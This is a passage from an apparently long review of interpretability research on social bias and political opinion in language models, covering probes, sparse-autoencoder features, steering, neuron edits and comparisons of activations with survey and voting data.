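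Estimated influence on the output peaked much later than the probes did, at the last layer of every model. The gap between the two peaks was 53% of the network's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, because everything that affects the answer has to pass through the last layer, and the linear estimate is most accurate there since little computation follows. Influence was already detectable before the probes peaked, at layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in Gemma and Qwen, so the gap doesn't mean that the information goes unused until the last layer.

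The result still matters for choosing where to intervene. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) describes steering vectors for eight kinds of bias, each applied at the layer where the examples were easiest to separate linearly. That layer may not be where a change most affects the answer.

### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so removing it does not test a clear hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses each activation as a mixture of features from a large learned set, with only a few active at a time. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. Its decoder then multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild h. *SteerRM* (2026) gives a common form of the quantity that training minimises:

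loss = |h − Dec(f)|² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many or strong features. With λ = 0.2, a reconstruction with a squared error of 0.1 and a total feature strength of 5 has a loss of 1.1. A reconstruction with a squared error of 0.5 and a total feature strength of 2 has a loss of 0.9, so training favours it even though it is less accurate.

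Training produces features without names, so researchers usually collect the texts in which a feature is most active and have a language model describe what those texts share. This label describes when the feature is active, but it may not describe how the feature affects the output.

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet by adding multiples of each feature's direction to the residual stream while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general abilities, but within this range some effects did not match the features' labels. Strengthening a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Strengthening a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers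 by 21.6%, while strengthening a feature about immigration itself increased them by only 3.9%. Other features behaved more as their labels suggested. Strengthening one for neutrality and another for multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested.

A feature's label can also fit at one steering strength but not at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a feature in a small Qwen model that was most active when the model disclaimed being human. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strengthening the feature did not produce more of them. At a moderate strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, often less coherently than usual, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared.

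Labels for social groups may also be too broad. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* questions a 2024 demonstration in which removing gender features made an occupation classifier less biased. Features that only track particular tokens in the biographies might produce that result, without any general representation of gender.

### Removing features one at a time

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for features involved in stereotyping. They used four existing sets, two trained on English text (Llama-Scope and Gemma-Scope) and two trained on several languages (Llama-Multi and Qwen-Multi). In each ambiguous story, they compared a feature's activation at the stereotyped answer, such as "grandfather", with its activation at the alternative, such as "grandson". For each social category, they kept the three features with the largest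 differences at each layer and component type.

Of the 1,741 Llama-Scope features the researchers kept, 139 had public labels, and 123 of those labels matched the category for which the researchers had selected the feature. The labels fell into recognisable families, such as pronouns, kinship, mental illness and body weight. This is good evidence that the features respond to groups but weaker evidence that they encode stereotypes, because a feature for old age could respond more to "grandfather" than to "grandson" without encoding any stereotype about old people and phones.

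The researchers also looked for the output token closest to each feature's direction. For 46.9% of the Llama-Scope features, the match was closer than for 99% of random directions. This was true of only 8.8% of the Llama-Multi features, which describe the same model. The closest token could also be misleading, as with one feature that matched "OLD" but concerned computer code.

To test what the features do, they set one feature to zero, rebuilt the activation and let the model continue:

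â = Dec(Enc(a) ⊙ m)

Here m is a list of ones with a zero in the removed feature's position, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. They measured the change in bias on SHADES, a separate collection of stereotypes that covers every one of their four languages except Turkish.

| Feature set | Features active at once | Mean change in bias | Removals that lowered bias | Significant reductions | Features acting alike across languages |
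|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 50 | −0.055 | 62.5% | 9.6% | 18% |
| Gemma-Scope | about 158 | −0.016 | 58.1% | 3.1% | 6% |
| Qwen-Multi | about 26,893 | −0.0008 | 50.6% | 4.3% | 6% |
| Llama-Multi | about 10,827 | +0.0002 | 43.4% | 1.8% | 7% |

Removing a feature could raise measured bias as well as lower it. For disability, removals from Llama-Scope raised it by 0.280 on average, while removals from Gemma-Scope lowered it by 0.090. A feature that responds to a stereotype may therefore support it or work against it. If removals had no effect, about 2.5% would still look like significant reductions at the usual 5% threshold, and only Llama-Scope's share is far above that.

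The choice of autoencoder clearly matters, because the two Llama sets give very different results for the same model. The sets differ in several ways, and Tumurchuluun and colleagues do not attribute the gap to any one of them. One plausible reason is that zeroing one of roughly 10,800 active features is a much smaller change than zeroing one of 50.

The researchers counted a feature as acting alike across languages if the standard deviation of its effects was less than half the size of their mean. Effects of −0.08, −0.10 and −0.12 would qualify, with a ratio of about 0.2. By this criterion, 6 to 18% of features acted alike across languages and none did across social categories. But with only three languages, independent random noise would qualify 7 to 11% of the time, depending on how one calculates the standard deviation. Only the 18% for Llama-Scope is clearly higher. In that set, but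 not in the other three, the features that acted alike across languages also reduced bias more than the others did. The researchers had chosen each feature for a particular category, so it is not surprising that none acted alike across categories.

### Race and ethnicity in hospital notes

To find neurons to change, *Tracing the Latent Threads* started with its probes, which had learned race either from explicit labels or from mentions of languages and countries. For each direction a probe had learned, the researchers searched the last four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B for neurons whose output pointed the same way. They then looked at which vocabulary words each neuron's output favoured, and kept the neurons whose words fitted the group.

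Some of these words were disturbing. In all three models, neurons for Native Americans favoured words such as "colonial", and a Qwen neuron for Black Americans favoured "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation". Training text that condemns racism could produce such a neuron as easily as racist text.

The researchers gave the models sentences from real hospital notes that mentioned a patient's language or country, and asked them to classify the patient as White, Black or African American, or Asian. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. This was also Qwen's most common error, with 27 cases. Mistral's most common error was classifying White patients as Black, with 16 cases. Russian was the most common language among the White patients, so some of Llama's answers may reflect geography more than ideas about race.

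To change the answers, the researchers multiplied the chosen neurons' positive activations by −5 and their negative ones by 5, so that every neuron made the words it normally favours less likely. With neurons found from explicit labels, this eliminated the most common error in all three models. The right answer replaced it in all of Qwen's cases, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's. Neurons found from languages and countries had weaker effects. This was true even in Llama, where those for Asian patients were more active on these notes than the ones found from explicit labels, so high activity was a poor guide to influence. Stronger edits damaged the models, and with a factor of 20 Qwen gave no usable answer 63% of the time.

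This is convincing evidence that the neurons can change the answer, but it does not show that they caused the original error. Changing neurons that favour the word "Asian" a few layers from the output can make that answer unlikely, whatever led the model to it. Two options then remain, one of them correct, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers take the remaining errors as a sign that the model spreads such information over many parts.

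### Steering a judgement of competence

Fuentes and Mueller tested by steering whether their expertise direction, built from statements by experts and beginners, affects what models do. They added a multiple of the direction e to the activations h at a middle layer:

h̃ = h + αe

When α was positive, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B answered questions about professions in more difficult language, as measured by two standard readability formulas. When it was negative, the language became easier. The researchers then had three models decide whether to hire candidates for an IT job based on 111 CVs. The table shows the share of candidates hired.

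| Model | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

In Llama, adding the expertise direction slightly increased hiring, and subtracting it cut hiring by more than half, even though the rejected candidates often had the higher expertise scores. From that correlation alone, one might have expected adding the direction to reduce hiring, which is why a correlation cannot replace an intervention.

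Fuentes and Mueller argue that models can have biased representations of competence even when their behaviour looks fair. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, and the difficulty of answers hardly varied with a user's race or gender, though it did vary with income. Their steering experiments show that a large push along the expertise direction can change decisions, but not whether the much subtler differences between groups do. A closer test would shift one group's activations by exactly the distance between that group and another. If the decisions stayed the same, the difference would exist in the activations but have no effect on that task.

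Testing whether a model uses what can be read from its activations requires fine control over the size of the change to those activations. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) presents a method for this that uses an activation's projection onto a gender direction. The method reduced gender bias in models' predictions.

### "Male to female" in a dictator game

Sociologists have begun to use language models as stand-ins for people in experiments. *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) examines how an assigned gender affects a model's decisions in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. Llama-3.1-8B played with $20 and a randomly assigned gender and age. The instructions also randomly varied whether the player could take money as well as give it, and whether the two players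 would meet afterwards.

In 571 of 1,000 rounds without steering, the model followed the rules and got the sums right. It gave $10 in 65% of these rounds and nothing in the rest. Players described as female gave money slightly more often than those described as male, but the difference was not statistically significant (logistic regression coefficient 0.21, p = 0.26).

Ma then calculated a "male to female" vector, the average activation for female players minus the average for male players. Overlap with the vectors for the other conditions could distort it, so Ma removed this overlap. For age, the formula is:

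v(gender | age) = v(gender) − [v(gender) · v(age) / |v(age)|²] v(age)

If v(gender) were (2, 1) and v(age) were (1, 0), removing the gender vector's component along the age vector would leave (0, 1). Ma then projected the gender vector onto a decision vector, the difference between the activations for giving $10 and for giving nothing. Ma added multiples of this projection, from −30 to 30, to the residual stream at each of 31 layers, which made 1,891 versions of the experiment with 1,000 rounds each.

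The difference between female and male players was significant in 320 versions. Female players gave more often in 315 of them, even in versions that pushed the model away from "female". The strength of the push barely correlated with the result. Ma takes this as a sign of complex interactions inside the model, but maintains that the method can substantially change the effect of gender.

A simpler explanation is that the edits had little effect on the difference between the sexes. If the true coefficient stayed at about 0.21, its value without steering, roughly a fifth of repetitions would produce a significant result by chance, almost always a positive one. That is close to the 17% that Ma found. There is also reason to expect little change from the design, because projecting the gender vector onto the decision vector keeps only the part that lies along the decision vector. The edit therefore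 gave male and female players the same push towards giving or not giving, and contained nothing else about gender.

Ma confines the study's claims to the inside of the model, and says that conclusions about human behaviour would need separate comparisons with people.

### Other models, other tasks and redundant information

Even a clear effect establishes reliance only for the model and task tested. *What Changed?* (2022) applied causal mediation analysis to several models and found that the layers containing the most influential attention heads differed between models. *Tracing the Latent Threads* identified neurons that changed guesses about patients' race, but did not test whether they affect diagnoses or treatment. A successful intervention also cannot show where an association came from. A model could use a link between nurses and women in the same way whether it learned the link from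 labour statistics or from jokes.

A null result is harder to interpret because a model may hold the same information in several places. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) trained classifiers on the outputs of attention heads to tell stereotyped sentences from ones that reverse the stereotype. The classifiers were right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 Small and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B. Removing about 5% of the neurons from their input reduced their accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza removed the most important neurons from the running models, Llama's preference for the stereotyped sentence fell only from 58.2% to 57.7%, where 50% would be neutral, and GPT-2's fell even less.

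D'Souza attributes the small effect to redundancy. The removed neurons may supply only part of the stereotype signal, while the rest bypasses them through the residual stream. Another explanation is that the classifiers relied on something the models did not use. A classifier given only GPT-2's initial embeddings, before any layer had processed the sentence, also reached 73%. It could have done so by learning which words are common in stereotyped sentences. If the other classifiers did the same, the neurons they relied on may have had little to do with the models' preferences.

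Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen demonstrated redundancy more directly, though not for social groups. Their Qwen model could still write a recipe for tomato soup when they suppressed any one of three features. When they suppressed all three, the recipe kept its sentence structure, but placeholder text replaced its content. By a strict check, 7 of 72 answers across their test prompts contained such text, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they disturbed the activations by the same amount in random directions. A researcher who suppressed the features only one at a time would have concluded that the model needed none of them.

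Researchers can guard against this mistake by training a new probe on the later layers after an edit. If the new probe can still read the stereotype there, the edit was too weak to show whether the model relies on it.

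## Activations compared with the survey answers of real groups

An intervention can show that a model uses an association, but checking whether a real group shares it requires data about people. Researchers have therefore compared activations with politicians' votes and ordinary people's survey answers. The agreement is often impressive, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the model and how much from the survey data that researchers used to train their probes.

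### Legislators and news outlets

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a direction from liberal to conservative. To train probes, they needed many people with known political positions, so they used DW-NOMINATE, a score political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. It runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and members who usually vote together get similar scores. The researchers had scores for the president and everyone who served in the 2019–2021 Congress, 552 politicians in total.

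The researchers asked three chat models (versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna) for a statement by each politician, and started the reply with the politician's name and "said that". They recorded the output of every attention head at this point, before the model had written anything itself. They then trained a linear probe on each head to predict the scores of half the politicians, and tested it on the other half. In all three models, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores. When the scores were shuffled, the correlation was about 0.15. Nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones.

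Much of this correlation could come from party alone. Democrats and Republicans in Congress vote so differently that their scores barely overlap. Suppose the parties are equal in size, and a probe places every Democrat to the left of every Republican but orders the members of each party at random. Its rank correlation with the true scores would be 0.75. If its order within each party correlates with the true order at r, the overall correlation is 0.75 + 0.25r, so an overall correlation of 0.85 requires an r of only 0.4. The probes probably capture some differences within parties, but with a much lower correlation than the overall one.

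The prompts contained little besides a name, and DW-NOMINATE scores are public, so the models could have memorised the scores. Kim and colleagues raised this possibility and tested it with 400 news outlets. They had the models begin a report from each outlet and applied the probes trained on politicians, without retraining them. They compared the predictions with slant ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels each include a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst. The average prediction of the 32 best heads correlated with these ratings at 0.80 in Llama 2, 0.76 in Mistral and 0.72 in Vicuna.

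Memorised scores for politicians could not produce this result, so the models must represent something that politicians and news outlets have in common. Adding the probes' directions to the activations also shifted the slant of the models' essays on all nine policy issues tested, including abortion and gun control. But people write a great deal about Fox News's politics, so a model can learn an outlet's reputation without learning anything about what its viewers think.

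Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Congress, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.88, and extended it to the 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004. For the Parliament, the best heads reached only 0.42 in Llama 2, 0.46 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.67 in Llama 3.1. American Congresses from the same years gave 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data can't explain the drop. Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament appear less often in English text. The Parliament also has many parties, so its scores probably lack the clean split that raises the American correlations. The same heads tended to work best for both legislatures, which suggests that the models represent the two kinds of politics partly in the same way.

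As a control, Nourji prompted the models to spell each American politician's name backwards. Probes trained on the activations from this task still predicted the scores with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, roughly what party alone would give. A model therefore represents a well-known politician's leaning as soon as it reads the name, even when the task doesn't involve writing from that politician's point of view.

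Few ordinary voters are well known, and many hold liberal views on one issue and conservative views on another. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered a model along directions learned from DW-NOMINATE scores. The directions transferred well to detecting political bias in text, but less well to simulating how people vote. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that a single political axis can mix distinct concepts, and they use several axes instead. To test a claim about the public, researchers need its answers to particular questions.

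### Predicting a group's answers to a poll

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a collection of questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys that many researchers now use. For each question, OpinionQA gives the share of each group that chose each answer. To get a model's prediction for a group such as Democrats, researchers can show the model an earlier survey question answered "Democrat", give it a short self-description that mentions being a Democrat, or tell it to play a Democrat. They then record the probability that the model assigns to each answer option.

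*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, ICLR 2026) compared models' own predictions of survey answers with predictions from probes for 22 groups. The probes' predictions were 52 to 66% closer to the groups' real answers. They also came close to matching fine-tuning, which took nearly 300 times as much computation.

"Closer" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution q is from the real distribution p:

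KL(p, q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

Suppose 60% of a group answers yes and 40% no. A model that predicts 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.311, and a probe that predicts 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0.105. The probe's divergence is 66% lower, but its prediction is still 20 percentage points off.

Paper Notes' *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, an online summary of the study, describes the probe as a logistic regression with one list of weights for each answer option. The researchers trained it on real answers to 70% of the questions and tested it on questions not used in training. The summary reports that the divergence fell by 66% on two-option questions and 52% on three-option questions for Llama-3.1-8B, and by 82% and 71% for Vicuna.

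The researchers traced the gap between probes and outputs to unembedding, the model's final step, in which a table converts the residual stream into token scores. The information the probes used appeared around layers 10 to 15 of 32 and was still present in the last layer before unembedding, where probes did as well as at any other layer. When the researchers retrained the table and left the rest of Llama unchanged, Llama's divergence fell by 62% on two-option questions and 46% on three-option questions, which was most of the improvement the probes had achieved.

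This shows where the gap is but not what caused it. Training a model to predict the next word in ordinary text does little to make its probabilities for "A" and "B" match the percentages in a poll. Retraining the table on survey results does train for that match, and so does training a probe.

Other kinds of output might also narrow the gap. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) distinguishes the answers a model gives when it takes on a group's identity from the percentages it states when asked how the group would answer. A model that answers inaccurately in the role might still state accurate percentages, which would make reading its activations unnecessary. However, the paper warns that stated percentages can resemble the overall distribution of a group's real answers but still get the most common answer wrong.

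Jahanparast and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the attention heads and found features that were active almost only when the prompt mentioned a particular group. To steer the model from one group to another, they set the first group's features to zero and raised the second group's features to several times their usual strength. According to Paper Notes, this reduced the divergence between the model's predictions for the two groups by 44% on average. The reduction was 94% for steering from people without a high school diploma to college graduates and 37% for steering from atheists to Protestants.

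The target in this measure was the model's own prediction for the second group, not that group's survey answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the features carry information about group identity that affects the model's output. It is no evidence that this information is accurate, because a model that wrongly predicts college graduates' answers could score equally well.

### Voters in six countries

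Probes can also be trained on the positions of political parties instead of survey answers. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) took these positions from voting-advice websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and trained a probe to recognise each party's statements from a model's activations. They then searched the middle and upper layers for neurons whose output pointed along the probe's direction or directly against it, and kept a neuron only if reversing its contribution made the party's name less likely. Making the selected neurons more active raised the score of party names even when the question was about ice cream, while random changes of the same size had no significant effect.

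Next, the researchers gave the models descriptions of imaginary voters, including their age, education, income and opinions, and recorded how active each party's neurons were. By averaging over many voters, they could estimate, for example, the age profile of each party's supporters. They compared these estimates, and estimates based on the models' stated vote probabilities, with surveys from national elections in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand to see which were closer.

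The neurons often did better, but their advantage varied by country and topic. It was most consistent for age, education and employment in the United States and Britain. For income, they did well in Canada and had mixed results in the United States. For opinions on immigration, they did comparatively badly in Germany and better in New Zealand, where they had been weaker on demographic attributes. The advantage was usually larger in models that had been post-trained, perhaps because post-training changes a model's answers more than its internal associations. Giving the models the party positions directly in the prompt often worked less well than using the neurons, so the party data alone don't explain the gains.

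A gain here means only that the neurons were closer to the survey than the model's output was, and the output may have been far off. The comparison also uses information from the surveys, because the researchers weighted the imaginary voters to match the real mix of ages, incomes and other traits. Neurons that did not respond to age could still give every party an electorate with roughly the country's age profile, which is often close to that of the party's actual voters.

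Someone without a survey also needs to know in advance when estimates from the neurons are reliable. Ball and colleagues recommend using them when the model's output probabilities are spread evenly over the categories. But the regression behind this advice included only cases in which the neurons gave the better estimates, so it can't establish that the rule distinguishes those cases from the others. Ball and colleagues describe the method as a complement to surveys, not a substitute for them.

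The same four researchers had been more sceptical a year earlier. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, used an earlier version of the method on 14 models and the German election of 2021. They measured how evenly the neurons spread a group's support over six parties, using normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pₙ log₂ pₙ / log₂ N

Here pₙ is the share of party n and N is the number of parties. An even split has an entropy of 1. If a group gives one party 60%, another 20% and the other four 5% each, its entropy is 0.69.

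In the German survey, the entropy of the vote within groups of different political leanings ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, because people on the far left and far right concentrate their votes on a few parties. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the entropy was between 0.96 and 0.98 for every group, so the vote split read from its neurons was nearly even for all of them. Entropy also varied little between groups in most of the other models. Most base models leaned towards the AfD, a right-wing populist party, while post-trained versions shifted towards the centre-right CDU and other parties. Rewording the description of a voter substantially changed some models' predictions.

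The base version of Qwen2.5-7B came closest to the actual election result, but its entropies for groups did not match the survey's. A model can get a national total right while being wrong about every group if its errors cancel out.

These findings are compatible with the later ones. The 2026 study used more carefully chosen neurons and compared two estimates to see which was closer to the survey. Even if neurons distinguish voters too weakly to describe any group well, estimates based on them can still be closer to the survey than the model's answers.

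### Comparing the distances between groups

A probe that predicts each group's answers fairly well may still miss how the groups differ from one another. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, examined these differences directly with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares two sets of distances between the same items. Here the items are social groups, and one set of distances comes from their survey answers and the other from a model's activations.

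Robbani measured the difference between two groups' survey answers with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement along the answer scale that would turn one group's answers into the other's. Suppose 50% of one group agrees with a statement, 30% is unsure and 20% disagrees, while in another group 30% agrees, 30% is unsure and 40% disagrees. Moving 20% of the first group two steps, from agreeing to disagreeing, makes the percentages match, so the distance is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4. Robbani averaged this distance over up to 300 questions for each pair of groups. For the model, the distance between two groups was one minus the cosine similarity of the model's activations for them.

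The last step is a rank correlation between the two sets of distances. With three groups, there are three pairs:

| Pair | Survey distance | Rank | Model distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.30 | 3 | 0.05 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.25 | 2 | 0.06 | 3 |

If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n the number of pairs, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

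The closest pair is the same in the model as in the survey, but the other two pairs are in the wrong order. The model's distances are all much smaller than the survey's, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

Comparing distances between groups does not require training on the survey answers, as probes do. But the distances measure only how much the groups' answers differ, not what the groups believe. If every group gave the opposite answer to every question, the survey distances would stay the same, so a model that had every group's opinions backwards could score perfectly.

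Robbani compared 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, using answers from 15 Pew surveys. The main model was Mistral-7B, and Robbani measured how well its activations matched the survey answers at 1,089 places in the model, including each of its 1,024 attention heads. With so many heads, the best one could reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 by chance, even when Robbani shuffled the groups. The first column of figures in the next table avoids this problem because Robbani chose the head using one part of the data and scored it on another. The next two columns are for a single head in layer 11.

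| Groups defined by | Best head, held-out data | Layer 11 head, no question in prompt | Layer 11 head, question in prompt | Effect of swapping identity (% of error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 3.6 |
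| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 9.2 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 1.2 |

A match of up to 0.63 is substantial, but some of it comes from the wording of the prompts. "Democrat aged 18 to 29" and "Democrat aged 30 to 49" are similar phrases, and the people they describe have similar opinions. Robbani measured the similarity of the phrases with a small text encoder, and these similarities alone matched the survey at 0.21 to 0.64. After Robbani controlled for phrase similarity, the layer 11 head still matched the survey at 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six types of group. The largest drop was for education and income, from 0.67 to 0.35.

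The remaining match may reflect quite simple knowledge. For groups defined by age and party, a model could do well just by representing that party divides Americans more than age does. This is true and relevant to surveys, but it isn't enough to work out what young Democrats think about any issue.

The match was weakest for groups defined by race and religion on nearly every check. It was no longer significant after the control for wording, and it depended on how the prompt introduced the group, with the best head scoring 0.16 on one phrasing and 0.45 on another. Robbani repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and two versions of it that other researchers had trained to simulate people. The results were similar, and race and religion was again the only type of group to fail the significance test. A good match for parties or income levels therefore doesn't justify trusting a model's arrangement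 of racial groups.

The match was also weaker when the prompt included a survey question for the model to answer than when it only described a person. This was true for every type except race and religion, and for education and income the match almost disappeared.

### Changing the group without changing the answer

To measure how much a group's identity affects the model's answers, Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt. On average, this moved the prediction only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers. The total error was about 0.37, so the effect was under 2% of the error. On the questions used for the table, the effect averaged 3.2% of the error, and a post-trained version of Mistral gave 3.9%. The post-trained version's predictions moved in the right direction more reliably, but its errors were almost twice as large.

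Comparing the change in the prediction with the total error makes the model look slightly less responsive than it is, because much of the error concerns Americans in general rather than the group. It is fairer to compare the change with the real gap between the groups. In one example, the response was still weak by this measure. People aged 18 to 29 differed from those aged 50 to 64 by 11 percentage points, and swapping the identity moved the prediction by 1.7 points, or about 15% of the gap.

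Robbani then used activation patching, replacing the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer with those from another group's prompt. Patching layer 11 had a clear effect for groups defined by race and ideology, 42% as large as the effect of swapping the whole prompt. Yet this type of group had one of the poorer matches with the survey. The types with the best matches showed no effect that survived correction for multiple tests. When Robbani patched only the layer 11 head from the table, predictions for groups defined by race and religion moved away from the truth.

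Robbani concludes that researchers can read a group's opinions from activations that do not arrange groups as a survey does, and that activations can have this arrangement without the model using it. The evidence about whether the model uses the arrangement is the most limited. Robbani ran the patching tests only on Mistral-7B, a 2023 model that is small by current standards, with twelve pairs of groups for each type. The tests almost always changed one layer at a time, so redundant copies elsewhere in the network could have hidden an effect. They measured the probabilities of answer letters, and identity may matter more when a model writes freely.

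### A baseline that ignores the group

Robbani also trained probes to predict groups' answers from Mistral's activations, training each probe on all but one group of a type and testing it on the group left out. A probe on the layer 11 head alone came 21 to 31% closer to the survey than the model's answers did. Jahanparast and colleagues also found that probes were more accurate than outputs. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the outputs' error, since making them less extreme reduced the error for age and party only from 0.300 to 0.298.

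The group-blind baseline did much better. It uses no language model and ignores which group it is predicting. It averages the other groups' real answers to the same question, so if three groups support a policy at 60%, 70% and 80%, it predicts 70% for a fourth. For age and party, its average error was 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the best probe. For education and income, the figures were 0.135 and 0.234.

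The baseline does well because most groups of Americans answer most questions in broadly similar ways, so knowing the question helps predict the answers more than knowing the group does. A probe can also benefit from this similarity, because its training data include other groups' answers to the same question. It can learn, for example, that about 70% of people support a policy, and use the activations only to recognise which question the prompt contains.

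A further test suggests that this is largely what happened. For each question, Robbani ranked the groups by their predicted answers and compared that ranking with the real one. The average correlation was 0.02 to 0.07 for the probe on all of layer 11 and 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers, while two surveys of the same groups would correlate at 0.81 to 0.86. The probes had learned roughly how Americans answer each question, but almost nothing about which groups would agree with it most.

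This is compatible with the match of 0.63 between the model's distances and the survey's, because the survey distances are averages over hundreds of questions. Averaging brings out broad divisions, such as the one between parties, and a model can represent those without representing which way a group leans on a given question, or by how much.

### What a probe trained on survey answers can show

A probe trained on survey answers combines the model's activations with data about the population, so its accuracy comes partly from that data. High accuracy is evidence that the activations help predict the answers, but it does not show that the survey was unnecessary, because the probe could not have been trained without it.

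How serious this problem is depends on what the researchers hold back for testing. Robbani held back a group, so the probe was trained on other groups' answers to the same questions. Averaging those answers is simpler and more accurate than using the probe. Jahanparast and colleagues held back questions, which is a harder test because there are no answers to the new questions to average. Their probes must get information about the topic from the activations, so their results are better evidence that models have learned something about public opinion.

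Even a probe tested on new questions can learn general patterns in survey answers from its training questions, such as how rarely 90% of a group agrees. A researcher could measure this effect by using the average answer distribution from the training questions as the prediction for every new question. The researcher could also train a probe on prompts that contain the question but don't name a group. If that probe did nearly as well as the original, the activations would be informative about Americans in general and not about the 22 groups.

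Probes trained on other kinds of data avoid part of the problem. Kim and colleagues trained probes on politicians' votes and then tested them on news outlets, and Ball and colleagues trained probes on party positions and then tested them on voters. Both studies made their final comparison with people or organisations whose answers were not used to train the probe, but the resulting claim is more indirect, because a party's platform is a poor guide to why someone votes for it.

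Another difficulty would remain even without any training on survey data. Language models learn from text that includes Pew's published results and newspaper reports about them. If that text says that most Republicans oppose a policy, a model's activations may predict Republicans' answers because of those reports. The activations would then repeat the results of an existing survey and go out of date as it does. Kim and colleagues' worry about memorised DW-NOMINATE scores is an example of this problem.

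Surveys conducted after a model was trained can rule out this kind of copying. The 2026 study of elections partly meets this condition, because six of its seven models came out before the American election of November 2024. The United States was also among the countries where its method worked best. But the ages and education levels of each party's voters change slowly, so the survey from the previous election would also have predicted them well.

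To replace a survey, a probe would have to predict something that older surveys and other groups' answers do not, such as a sudden change of opinion within one group. None of these studies tested whether a probe can do this. Such predictions would be hardest for people who write little and so contribute little training text, and Ball and colleagues say that surveys remain essential for underrepresented populations.

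## Models with known, restricted or altered training

OLMo's gender readings correlate with the share of women in its training text, but a correlation can't show that the text produced the readings. If the text did produce them, training on different text should change them. Researchers have tried this by removing articles, tuning models on the novels of one decade and training new models only on old print. Later training can also alter a reading so that it no longer reflects the original text, which is a particular concern for chat assistants.

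### Tracing an association to particular articles

Word vectors are cheap to retrain, so they allow the most direct test. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, wanted to know which articles in 20 years of the *New York Times* led word vectors to link science with men and the arts with women. They define an article's contribution as the difference it makes to the score:

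contribution of p = B(w) − B(w̃)

B is the effect size from the word embedding association test, w is the set of vectors trained on every article, and w̃ is the set trained on every article except p.

Retraining once for each of more than a million articles would take far too long, so the researchers estimate the result. They subtract one article's counts of neighbouring words from the totals that GloVe fits, and work out how far each of the test's words would move:

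w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹(g̃ᵢ − gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the slope of the training error at the word's current vector, g̃ᵢ is the slope at the same point with the article's counts removed, and Hᵢ is how quickly the slope changes as the vector moves. For example, a vector might have a single entry, 0.5, where training has brought the slope to 0. If removing an article makes the slope 0.2 and Hᵢ is 2, the new entry is 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4.

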